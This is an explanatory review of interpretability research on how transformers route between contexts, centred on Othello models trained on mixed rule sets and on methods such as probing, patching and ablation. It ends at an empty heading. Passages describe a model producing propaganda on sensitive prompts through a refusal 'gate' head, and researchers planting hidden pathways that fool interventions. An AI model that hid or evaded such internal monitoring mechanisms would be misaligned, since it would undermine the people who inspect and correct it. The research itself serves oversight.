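# Localised routing in transformers: how a model selects between tasks and contexts

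## What context switching means in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes a sequence of symbols and produces a probability for each possible next symbol. The same weights have to handle very different inputs, such as requests in Spanish or English, code, and prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. For each input, the network selects which of its learned computations to apply. This selection is called routing, and whatever in the input determines it is the context. It is an open question whether routing is done by a small, identifiable set of parts or spread across the whole network.

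Two versions of the board game Othello illustrate the problem. In the standard game, a player who traps a line of opposing discs between two of their own flips every trapped disc. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) calls this game Classic and pairs it with a variant, NoMidFlip, in which only the two outermost trapped discs flip. Suppose Black traps a row of three white discs. All three turn black under Classic, but the middle one stays white under NoMidFlip. The move is legal in both games, and the record of play, a list of squares, is identical. But the boards now differ, and eventually the legal moves will too.

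A small transformer was trained on an even mixture of two games, Classic and NoMidFlip, with no labels to distinguish them. A perfect predictor would weight each game by how well it explains the moves so far. If both games look equally likely, and Classic allows ten moves where NoMidFlip allows eight, then a move that only Classic allows should get a probability of half of one tenth, or 5%. A move that both allow should get half of one tenth plus half of one eighth, or about 11%. Once a player makes a move that only one game allows, the other game's weight should fall to zero.

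Whether specific components make this selection matters to anyone who wants to check or control a model. Chawla and colleagues caution that a model's behaviour on inputs where the rules agree reveals little about the mechanism it uses on the rare inputs where they conflict. An engineer can monitor or adjust that mechanism if it consists of a few components. If it is spread across the network or has backups, a fix in one place may do nothing.

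### The parts of the network

A transformer receives its input as tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In the Othello model, a token is a move, with one token for each square and one for a skipped turn. This model converts each token into a vector of 512 numbers and passes the vectors through eight layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much later work has adopted. Each layer reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, equals at any depth the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A 512-dimensional stream can hold the state of the board along some directions and a hint about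 which game is being played along others.

Every layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of heads, eight per layer in the Othello model, which copy information from one token position to another. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head reads is separable from what it copies. The attention pattern sets where: it gives a weight to each position up to the current one. The values set what. In symbols, the output of a head at position *i* is

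$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head extracts and how it writes it back. Training fixes the two matrices, but the attention weights depend on the input. So a head can take part in routing in two ways. It can read from different positions in different contexts, or it can read from the same positions and pass on content that already differs.

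The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately and can combine facts that attention has already gathered there. For example, it can combine the fact that a disc sits in the middle of a trapped line with the fact that the game is probably NoMidFlip, which together imply that the disc keeps its colour. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the latest position into a score for every possible next move. The Othello model has 72 heads and MLPs in total that could in principle do the selecting.

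### Detecting, choosing and carrying out

Selection involves detecting the context, making a choice based on it, and carrying out that choice. In the Othello model, detection means extracting evidence from the moves about which game produced them. Making a choice requires that evidence to change which version of the board later computation uses. Carrying out the choice means finding the legal moves on that board and raising their scores. Different layers can do each of these jobs, and a component can detect the context very well without affecting the output.

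*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes language models that detect the same kind of prompt but respond to it differently. In four models, a simple classifier that read their internal vectors could tell politically sensitive Chinese prompts from ordinary ones with 94% to 99% accuracy. Of these models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave accurate answers in 88%.

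Frank then looked for the components that turn detection into refusal in a related model, Qwen3-8B. The detection signal forms in layers 15 and 16. A single attention head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, reads this signal and triggers heads several layers later, which amplify the push towards refusing. The gate cannot produce a refusal without these later heads. It supplies less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output, so a search for the heads with the largest direct contribution would miss it.

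### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest hypothesis is that a single routing component, one head or MLP, selects which context the rest of the model uses. If the Othello model had such a component, removing it would leave the model unable to distinguish between the games, and fixing its output to the setting for one game would make the model apply that game's rules. Intervening on the other 71 components would have neither effect, unless it blocked the evidence that the routing component needs.

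In a short path, a few components would split the job in sequence. One would sharpen the evidence, another would move it to where it is needed, and a third would apply it. Removing any one of them should do partial damage, and removing an early one should do the most because the later ones depend on it. Intervening on the whole path should give more control than intervening on any single part. Chawla and colleagues report such a path in layers 4 and 5 of their model.

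Both ideas fall under the circuit hypothesis, which Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) describe in *Is One Layer Enough?* as the view that components have specialised roles along distinct pathways. They also describe the iterative inference hypothesis, in which every layer slightly improves the contents of the residual stream. Applied to routing, this would mean gradual accumulation, where evidence for one game builds up smoothly with depth, no layer stands out, and intervening at any one layer shifts the outcome only slightly. They regard the two hypotheses as compatible, which seems right because a model could refine its guess at the next word over many layers while a small circuit fixes the language of that word.

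Language models show gradual refinement. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the top guesses in early layers are mostly very common tokens, which give way to more fitting ones as context accumulates. On multiple-choice questions, the models identified the available options in the first half of their layers and finalised the answer in the second. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) describes a more abrupt change, in which the ranking of the answer options stays stable after a fixed layer (layer 25 in one Qwen model). But both findings concern when an answer forms, and a model may have selected the rules for producing it much earlier.

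*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) offers a more relevant test. It examined how context changes the sentiment of a text in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The last four of the twelve layers accounted for 46% of the contextual processing, the middle four for 39% and the first four for 15%. The processing is not spread evenly, but the paper overstates the result by calling it "concentrated", since the share rises gradually with depth and is far from what a switch would produce.

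The remaining hypothesis is redundancy, meaning that a network might contain several components able to make the same selection, some of which contribute little until the main one fails. A well-known example outside routing is the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name, backup heads take over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists this as one of several cases of self-repair. Another is the Hydra effect, in which whole layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B compensate for one another.

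If routing has backups, removing one copy should have little effect unless the others are removed too. A component's importance then depends on what else has been removed, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) treats as central to the study of self-repair. A single removal has a small effect under both redundancy and gradual accumulation, so distinguishing them requires further removals. If routing accumulates gradually, it should degrade fairly steadily with each removal, but if it is redundant, it should degrade almost not at all until the last copy is removed.

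### What "localised" can mean

The claim that the Othello model chooses its rules "in layer 5" could mean that an observer can tell from that layer's vectors which game is being played, that changing those vectors changes the rules the model follows, or that the model cannot select the right rules without that layer. Researchers test these claims with different tools and often get conflicting results.

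*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that the place where information is easiest to read in a model need not be the place where the model uses it. The paper studies a vision transformer that counts objects in simple images, treating image patches as tokens and giving its answer from an extra summary token. Huang and Chang replaced the internal vector of an object in a one-object image with the vector of the same object from a two-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the count from one to two, even though a classifier could read the count from those vectors only weakly. In the final layers, the classifier exceeded 90% accuracy on the object vectors, but swapping them had no effect. The count was readable from the summary token by the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only at the end. These results come from one small model on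 an artificial task, and counting is not routing.

A similar gap appears in language models. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, reports that pushing a model's vectors along a direction found by a classifier did not change the model's behaviour at any strength tried. Replacing whole vectors with those from another input did change it, at particular layers. The classifier had probably found a direction that correlates with the syntactic property but that the model does not use to produce its output.

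What can be read from a layer also depends on the decoder. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of six transformers that make predictions from tables of data. With these decoders, early layers gave good predictions that the models' own output stage could not extract.

Two interventions on the same signal can point to different layers. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, asked where Qwen 3.5-2B, a 24-layer model, fixes the language of its answer. Given Chinese prompts, the model normally wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese. Adding a push towards English at layer 18 cut that to 0.3%. Removing the language signal in early or middle layers left the figure at 89%, and the large drop, to about 18%, came from removing it at layer 24. Layer 18 is therefore a good place to control the language, even though the signal proved indispensable at layer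 24. A plausible reason is that later layers rebuild a signal removed earlier, but no layers follow layer 24 to do so.

### Routers that engineers build in

In all of these models, any routing emerged from training, and researchers have to search for it. A mixture-of-experts model has a router built in. It replaces the single MLP in a layer with many, called experts, and the router scores them for each token. The layer sends the token to the experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs together, weighted by those scores. Researchers can read the scores directly because they already know where the router is.

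A router can select experts by context even when the context is detected elsewhere. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) examines a model that sent the word "bank" to largely different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", with an overlap of only 14% at the first two routing stages. The router receives only the vector for "bank", so attention must already have added information from the surrounding words to that vector.

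Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *BTS*, built gates between entire language models. They started from a model with 2.7 billion parameters and gave three copies of it further training, on code, mathematics and multilingual text. Then they froze all four and connected them with four "stitch layers", one after every five ordinary layers. The original model acts as a hub. Some stitch layers pass information from the hub to the experts, and the others update the hub's vector $h_0$ from the experts' vectors $h_i$:

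$$\tilde{h}_0 = g_0 h_0 + \sum_i g_i W_i h_i$$

The matrices $W_i$ translate each expert's vector into the hub's space. The stitch layer computes the gate values $g$, which add up to one, from the hub's vector at each token. Engineers chose where to put the gate, and training on next-token prediction determined how it responds.

Zhang and colleagues made prompts that move from translation examples to school mathematics problems to trivia questions, to see how the gates change. In the two prompts they show, the multilingual expert and the hub dominated the last stitch layer during the translations, the mathematics expert dominated during the problems, and the hub had the most weight during the trivia.

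BTS averaged 28.1 across the paper's benchmarks with either four or ten stitch layers, and 27.0 with a single stitch layer at the end. A router that picked one model for an entire prompt averaged 24.8, barely above the original model's 24.0, though it was also at a disadvantage because it ran one model at a time, while BTS runs all four.

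## How a switch is located, and how the methods can mislead

When engineers haven't built a router into a model, researchers usually start looking for a learned one by comparing two prompts that differ only in context. For example, the prompts might be "The opposite of 'small' in English is" and the same sentence with "French" instead of "English". A model that handles both should answer "big" to the first and "grand" to the second. The output stage gives every token a score, called a logit. The logit of "grand" minus the logit of "big", written *D*, measures how strongly the model favours the French answer. When *D* is 3.5, "grand" is about 33 times as probable as "big".

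The prompts differ only in context, so any difference between the internal vectors of the two runs comes from the context. Such differences will appear in nearly every layer, but most of them may be unrelated to the choice of answer.

### Reading the context with a probe

A linear probe takes the vector *h* from one layer, computes a weighted sum *w·h + b* and labels the context "French" if the result is positive. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on some prompts, measure accuracy on others, and repeat this at every layer to find where the probe can identify the context.

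High accuracy means little by itself. The vectors have thousands of entries, and a linear classifier with fewer training examples than dimensions can nearly always separate those examples, whatever their labels. Frank reports that probes for politically sensitive prompts can reach 100% accuracy, but so can probes trained on shuffled labels. When the probes were trained on all political categories but one and tested on the remaining category, those with real labels scored 91% to 100%, while those with shuffled labels fell to chance.

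A probe may also just detect the word "French" in the prompt, which requires no computation by the network. Running the same probe on the raw token vectors, or on an untrained copy of the network, shows how much of its accuracy depends on what the model has learned. Even if a probe passes these tests, the model may not use the signal it detects, as the object-counting transformer showed.

### Changing the activations

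Steering is the simplest way to test whether a model uses a direction to select a context. A researcher averages the vectors from many French prompts, subtracts the average for the matching English prompts to get *v*, and adds a multiple of *v* during an English run: *h' = h + αv*. If the model then answers in French, adding *αv* is enough to change the choice of language. At *α* = 1, the added vector equals the average difference between the two contexts. Much larger values can change the output through mechanisms that the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15. Adding a random vector of the same length is a good control.

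Activation patching uses real activations in place of an artificial push, and needs three runs. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes them for a model that switches from English to French when it meets a trigger sequence. The first run includes the trigger, and the researchers store every activation. The second replaces the trigger's vectors with noise, so the output goes back to English. The third repeats the second, except that one component gets its stored activation from the first run. For the "small" prompts, the English run can play the part of the noisy one, and the share of the effect that a component restores is

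$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{English}}}{D_{\text{French}} - D_{\text{English}}}$$

A value of 1 means that patching this one component transfers the whole French preference, so the component is sufficient in this setting. Patching in the other direction, from the English run into the French one, tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree when two heads are involved. If either head can trigger French alone, inserting one produces French, but removing one has no effect because the other remains. If French requires both heads, inserting one has no effect, though removing one is enough to prevent French.

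Patching thousands of components one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output, which assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. That assumption is likely to fail at a switch. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tried an approximation of this kind on a parenthesis-balancing task, but the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, so it returned to full patching. *RelP* (2025) proposes a different approximation, which came closer to full patching in tests on eight models, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

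Ablation removes a component's contribution without supplying one from the other context. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which can mislead because many components add much the same vector in every context and later layers depend on it. Deleting that vector may break the model even if the component has no role in routing. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over both contexts, which keeps the constant part and removes what distinguishes French from English. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on other prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative prompts for each test because the effect varied so much between prompts.

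### Tracing the answer back

Direct logit attribution requires no intervention. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers have written, so the gap between two answers can be split into one contribution per component:

$$\text{DLA}_c = \frac{c \odot g}{s} \cdot (w_{\text{grand}} - w_{\text{big}})$$

Here *c* is the component's output, and *s* and *g* are the scaling factors of the final normalisation, with *s* held at its value in the normal run. The two *w* vectors are the directions the output stage uses to score the two words. A single run gives this number for every head and MLP.

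McGrath and colleagues show that direct logit attribution approximates a component's direct effect, which is how much the output would change if that component changed and all others stayed the same. This makes the method good at finding the components that carry out a choice. It can miss a component that makes the choice, because that component may act entirely through later ones, as the refusal gate does, and its direct contribution can then be close to zero.

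### Exchanging a single direction

Patching a whole vector replaces everything in it, including information unrelated to the context. A narrower test exchanges only the component along one direction *u* of length 1:

$$h' = (I - P)\,h_{\text{target}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}, \qquad P = uu^{\top}$$

The matrix *P* keeps the part of a vector that lies along *u*, and *I − P* keeps the rest. If the coordinate along *u* is −2 in the English run and 3 in the French run, the exchange changes it from −2 to 3 and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged.

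Gradient descent can find *u*. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for what controls the choice between a claim in the prompt and a fact learned in training. They froze the model and adjusted only *u*, training on exchanges in both directions, so that after each exchange the model gave the answer belonging to the source prompt. Then they dropped the source prompt and set the coordinate by hand to one fixed number per context. This test is harder because a fixed number cannot carry details of a particular prompt the way a source vector might.

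The general method, distributed alignment search, allows more than one dimension and judges the result by how often an exchange produces the predicted answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that this score assumes separate variables occupy separate activations, which may not hold in real networks. The restriction to straight directions also matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm, so a good match from such a map would be no evidence of how the network works.

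### A sharp step without a switch

An invented example shows how easily these results can be misread. Suppose a model's behaviour depends only on its position along a "context B" direction. The position starts at zero, and layers 2 to 5 each add 0.3 on a B prompt and nothing on an A prompt. Behaviour switches to B if the total exceeds 1.0. Suppose also that patching doesn't change what later layers add, which is roughly what happens when a researcher patches only the last token and the later layers still read the context from earlier tokens.

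Copying the whole residual stream from the B run into the A run after layer 2, 3 or 4 gives a total of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and the model does not switch. Copying it after layer 5 gives 1.2, and the model switches. A plot of these results has a sharp step at layer 5, even though each of the four layers adds 0.3. Removing any one of the four layers from the B run leaves 0.9 and undoes the switch. Inserting any one layer's output into the A run gives only 0.3, so the model does not switch.

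Patching in the opposite direction changes the layer at which the step appears. If the A stream replaces the B stream after layer 2, the total drops to zero and the remaining three layers raise it only to 0.9, so the switch already fails at layer 2. A researcher who ran only one of the two experiments would locate the switch at layer 5 or layer 2, although neither layer controls it alone.

With the threshold at 0.5, no single layer looks necessary, because removing one leaves 0.9. Even removing two leaves 0.6, which is still above the threshold. The table compares both versions with a model in which layer 5 is the switch and adds the full 1.2 by itself.

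| Test | Gradual, threshold 1.0 | Gradual, threshold 0.5 | Layer 5 alone, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stream into A run: first layer that switches to B | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| A stream into B run: first layer that undoes B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Remove one layer's output from the B run | Any of the four undoes B | No effect | Only layer 5 undoes B |
| Insert one layer's output into the A run | No effect | No effect | Only layer 5 switches to B |

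The version with the lower threshold also looks like redundancy, because the behaviour does not change until the third removal. In this example, measuring the position along the direction as well as the answer would distinguish the two. The total falls by 0.3 with each removal, whereas an active backup would restore it.

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the output stage of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, to the vector after each layer and recorded when the model's top guess stopped changing. The second-ranked guess tended to settle after the first, the third after the second, and so on. They proposed that the model treats each rank as a separate task and moves between tasks by a discrete switch. This evidence has the same form as evidence for routing, although the tasks here are stages in forming a prediction rather than contexts set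 by the prompt.

In one text, the model's top guess was "artist" at the tokens "wanted" and "the". The guess settled at layer 25 for "wanted" and at layer 40 for "the". Feeding the output of layer 25 at "wanted" into layer 26 at "the" made the guess at "the" settle at layer 26. Across 200 token pairs, vectors taken from a token at or after its settling layer usually had this effect, and earlier vectors almost never did.

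Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret this step as a switch turning on, but the layer where it occurs varies from 25 to 40 between tokens, so such a switch would have no fixed location. The step also results partly from the experiment's design. Replacing the whole vector makes the second run largely continue the first, in which the guess had already stopped changing. The same step would appear even if the score of "artist" had risen gradually until it became the highest.

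A probe could tell which rank the model was working on with 91% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. Probing a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights still gave 86%, against 33% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the ordering comes from the architecture. The probe's success is therefore not evidence of a learned switch. They leave it to future work to find the responsible components by ablation.

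### Networks that compensate

The invented model did not respond to interventions, but real networks often do. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of every layer of Chinchilla 7B in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured the layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top token, and how much that score dropped when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also damage later layers.

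Later layers were making up the loss. In the examples shown, ablating one attention layer caused a later one, layer 20, to raise the same token's score more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up about 70% of the loss, so a layer that contributes 1.0 to the score would appear to contribute only 0.3.

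Earlier researchers had suspected that backup heads in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, but DeepMind trained this model without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later found self-repair on ordinary training text after removing single heads in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Some of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales what remains after a head's output is removed. A small drop after ablation therefore does not show that a dedicated backup exists, nor does it rule out that the ablated component is part of the routing. Researchers can look for compensation by comparing the direct contributions of later components before and after the ablation.

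### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Ablation can hide a component that matters, and exchanging a direction can make an irrelevant component appear to matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the second problem with a network of three hidden units. The network copies an input *x* to the first and third units, leaves the second at zero, and computes its output as twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore equals *x*, which reaches it through the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

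If we now run the network on 1 and patch in a run on 5, exchanging only the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The exchange appears to succeed completely, but it did not change the third unit, which carries the signal. Instead, it converted the difference between the inputs in the first unit into activity in the second, which is normally inactive.

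The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The aim was to shrink the gap between the two names' scores, but replacing the entire activation of the MLP in layer 8 widened it by 8%. Replacing the activation only along a trained direction in that MLP reduced the gap by 46.7%. When the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore was removed, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A trained direction in the residual stream reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference, and kept most of its effect after the same removal.

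Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the subtraction test to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal, and that unit also failed, with the patched output falling from 5 to 1.8. They also note that the direction in the MLP flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components can share a signal, so one may matter even if it doesn't flip the answer on its own.

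The reply weakens the subtraction test, but the problem for localisation remains, because a researcher who looked only at the 46.7% figure might place a signal in an MLP whose natural activity does not convey it. Comparing a direction with the whole component that contains it is an easy way to catch this mistake.

Researchers have since raised the same concern about other interventions. Grant and colleagues found that patching with average differences, reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into separate features) and exchanging trained subspaces all produced vectors outside the model's normal range. Geometry explains part of this effect. If the normal states fill a circle of radius *r*, combining the horizontal position of one state with the vertical position of another can produce a point outside the circle, up to *r*√2 from the centre. Grant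 and colleagues stress that this is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference, and that whether it matters depends on the claim being made.

To measure the harmful case, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and activated only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. They then trained subspaces on a pronoun task with these pathways present. Between 81% and 100% of the successful exchanges depended mainly on the pathways, provided that the pathways drove individual neurons out of their normal range. Optimisation evidently finds such shortcuts easily. Measuring the patched vector's distance from normal vectors did not reveal which interventions relied on the pathways, and on this task those interventions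 tended to produce vectors closer to normal.

A better test restricts later neurons to the range they show in normal runs and measures how much of the decision remains. It worked well for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed the test. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task failed it, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the genuine subspace. Interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism therefore seem uncommon in the smaller models, as far as this test can detect them.

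### Finding a place and changing it

The layer where patching locates a fact can be a poor guide to which layer to edit to change that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this with causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise and then restores one internal state at a time. Once the analysis accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Editing five layers at once did not strengthen the relationship between tracing results and editing success.

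Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that exchanging one direction is roughly equivalent to a common type of edit, a small rank-one change to an MLP's weights. Such an edit can work by activating a normally inactive pathway, whether or not the MLP stored the fact. Routing calls for the same caution, because a layer where steering works well may not be where the selection happens, as with the language signal in Qwen 3.5-2B.

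### What a strong claim should pass

The first check uses held-out inputs, because a search can overfit its sample. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a popular gradient-based method finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new examples from the same source. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends measuring this variation by the overlap between repeated searches, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. In Frank's case, the ten heads with the largest direct attribution had an average overlap of 0.66 across resampled data. The held-out set should also include new wordings, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different sentence templates activated different circuits. For example, a component found with "in French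 is" may have no role when the user writes in French.

The chosen component also has to outperform matched controls, such as heads from the same layer or directions of the same length. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares its circuits with randomly chosen connections. The best of a thousand heads will look impressive by chance, so a fair control repeats the selection on shuffled data.

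Interventions should insert the signal where it is absent and remove it where it is present. Researchers should also measure how unnatural the patched state is. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) does this in a study of merged models, and where its patches go beyond the natural range, it interprets only the order of the effects, not their size.

Internal measures need to be checked against what the model writes. In Phi-4-mini, removing the head that Frank identifies as the gate weakened several later heads, but the model still refused all 30 test prompts.

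The last check is to retrain the model from different random starting weights, since one network shows only one solution to the task. Repeating the analysis with different random seeds is a separate check. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 across 40 random seeds, even for the least stable image classes, but those seeds varied the circuit search and left the image models unchanged. Retraining is feasible for a small Othello model but usually too expensive for a model with billions of parameters. Researchers often test several model families instead, which can show that a type of mechanism recurs but not whether retraining with the same recipe would put it in the same place.

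## Two sets of Othello rules in one small model

Othello suits these tests because a short program can work out the correct board and the legal moves at any point in a game. Researchers can therefore compare a model's internal vectors with the true state of the game, which is rarely possible with ordinary text. Chawla and colleagues used Othello to study conflicting rules in work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They suggest that switching between contexts may rely on identifiable, localised mechanisms rather than diffuse processing. The evidence is strongest for one pair of games, Classic and NoMidFlip, while a second pair behaves quite differently.

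### How a transformer plays one game

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or any description of the board. It learns to predict legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise, and probes can recover the board from its internal vectors. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes are enough if they label each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move. Altering this internal board changes the moves the model predicts.

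A board probe can score well while using little information from the model. The player who moves on a square sets its first colour, so a guess that ignored every flip would get many squares right. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the Othello probes with a baseline of this kind, and the linear probe, at 0.99, did better than the baseline. The size of the problem depends on the rules. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) includes a variant with the usual placement rule but no flips, in which every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order. The square alone determines a disc's colour in that variant, so even a perfect probe score would not show that the model tracks the board.

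According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model predicts a move by first updating its internal board and then using the board to find the legal moves. A move is legal only if it traps a line of opposing discs. The neurons that check this condition are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, according to the summary of that work in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). In a model that has to play two games, the choice of game could therefore affect the board update, the search for legal moves, or both.

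The training data matter too. Cao and colleagues describe earlier research on a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games. It treated identical boards as different states, predicting a move after one opening but rejecting it after another that led to the same position. Championship games are scarce, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists 132,588 of them, compared with almost 24 million synthetic games. Chawla and colleagues used synthetic games in which both players pick legal moves at random, so their models had unusually good conditions for learning a clean internal representation of the board.

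### Several vocabularies for the same rules

An earlier experiment kept the rules of the game but varied the language the games were written in. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained the same kind of eight-layer model on games in several artificial languages, each with its own token for every square. They then trained a board probe on games in one language and tested it on games in another.

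When two languages had no tokens in common, this probe labelled only 53% of the squares correctly in the other language, compared with about 96% in its own. One shared token raised the figure to 82%, and two raised it to 97%. In models with 20 languages and no shared tokens, the languages formed clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters.

Interventions led to the same conclusion. Hua and colleagues used the probes to edit the board inside the model, then counted errors in the legal moves it predicted. In a model whose languages were not aligned, edits with a probe from the matching language gave an average of 0.28 errors, while edits with a probe from the other language gave 2.75, no better than the 2.68 without any edit. In an aligned model, the two probes did about equally well, with 0.19 and 0.20 errors.

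Further training in one language did not improve play in the other, even when the boards aligned almost perfectly. Improvement carried over only when the model gave all its predictions in a single output vocabulary.

This set-up requires very little routing, because the tokens identify the language almost immediately and the same squares are legal in every language. MetaOthello instead uses sets of rules that conflict.

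### Four games and three mixtures

Chawla and colleagues built four games on the same eight-by-eight board.

| Game | What happens to trapped discs | Where a player may move | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | All of them flip | Squares that trap opposing discs | One per square |
| NoMidFlip | Only the two at the ends of the line flip | As in Classic | As in Classic |
| DelFlank | They leave the board | Depends on neighbouring discs | As in Classic |
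| Iago | As in Classic | As in Classic | The same tokens, assigned to different squares |

NoMidFlip changes how the board is updated in Classic but not the test for a legal move. DelFlank changes both and also starts from a more spread-out position. Iago changes neither and serves as a control, since a model has to learn the same game through a scrambled vocabulary.

Chawla and colleagues trained each mixed model on 40 million games, half Classic and half from one other variant. For comparison, they also trained models on one variant each. All the models have the eight-layer architecture described earlier.

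### The right answer when the game is uncertain

Chawla and colleagues call a sequence of moves ambiguous if it is legal in both games but leads to different boards and different sets of legal next moves. On such a sequence, the ideal prediction for a move *x* after the moves *s* is a mixture:

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}$$

Here $V(s,g)$ is the set of moves that game *g* allows next, $|V(s,g)|$ is their number, and the indicator in the numerator is 1 if *x* is among them and 0 if not. The weight of each game comes from Bayes' theorem. Because the players choose at random among legal moves, a game that allowed *n* moves at some turn gave the observed move a probability of 1/*n*. The weight is therefore proportional to a product over all the turns so far:

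$$P(g \mid s) \propto \prod_{k} \frac{1}{|V(s_{<k},g)|}$$

It drops to zero as soon as a player makes a move that *g* forbids.

For example, suppose the two games have allowed the same number of moves on every turn except two, where Classic allowed 10 and 12 moves and NoMidFlip allowed 8 and 10. The turns with equal numbers cancel out. The products for the other two are 1/120 for Classic and 1/80 for NoMidFlip, which give weights of 0.4 and 0.6. No single move has ruled out either game, but NoMidFlip is now more likely because it allowed fewer alternatives to the moves played.

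If Classic allows 8 moves on the next turn and NoMidFlip allows 10, weights of 0.4 for Classic and 0.6 for NoMidFlip give a move that both allow a probability of 0.4/8 + 0.6/10 = 11%. A move that only Classic allows gets 5%, and one that only NoMidFlip allows gets 6%. To produce these probabilities, a model needs some representation of both boards and must keep estimating which game the moves come from. The routing here is a matter of degree, so a switch that always picked one game would give the wrong probabilities.

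Chawla and colleagues score a model by how close it comes to this ideal:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel U)}$$

*P* is the ideal distribution, *Q* is the model's prediction and *U* is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the second distribution approximates the first. A perfect model scores 1, uniform guessing scores 0, and a confidently wrong model scores below 0. Scores are comparable between games even when one game allows many more moves than the other.

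### One board for both games

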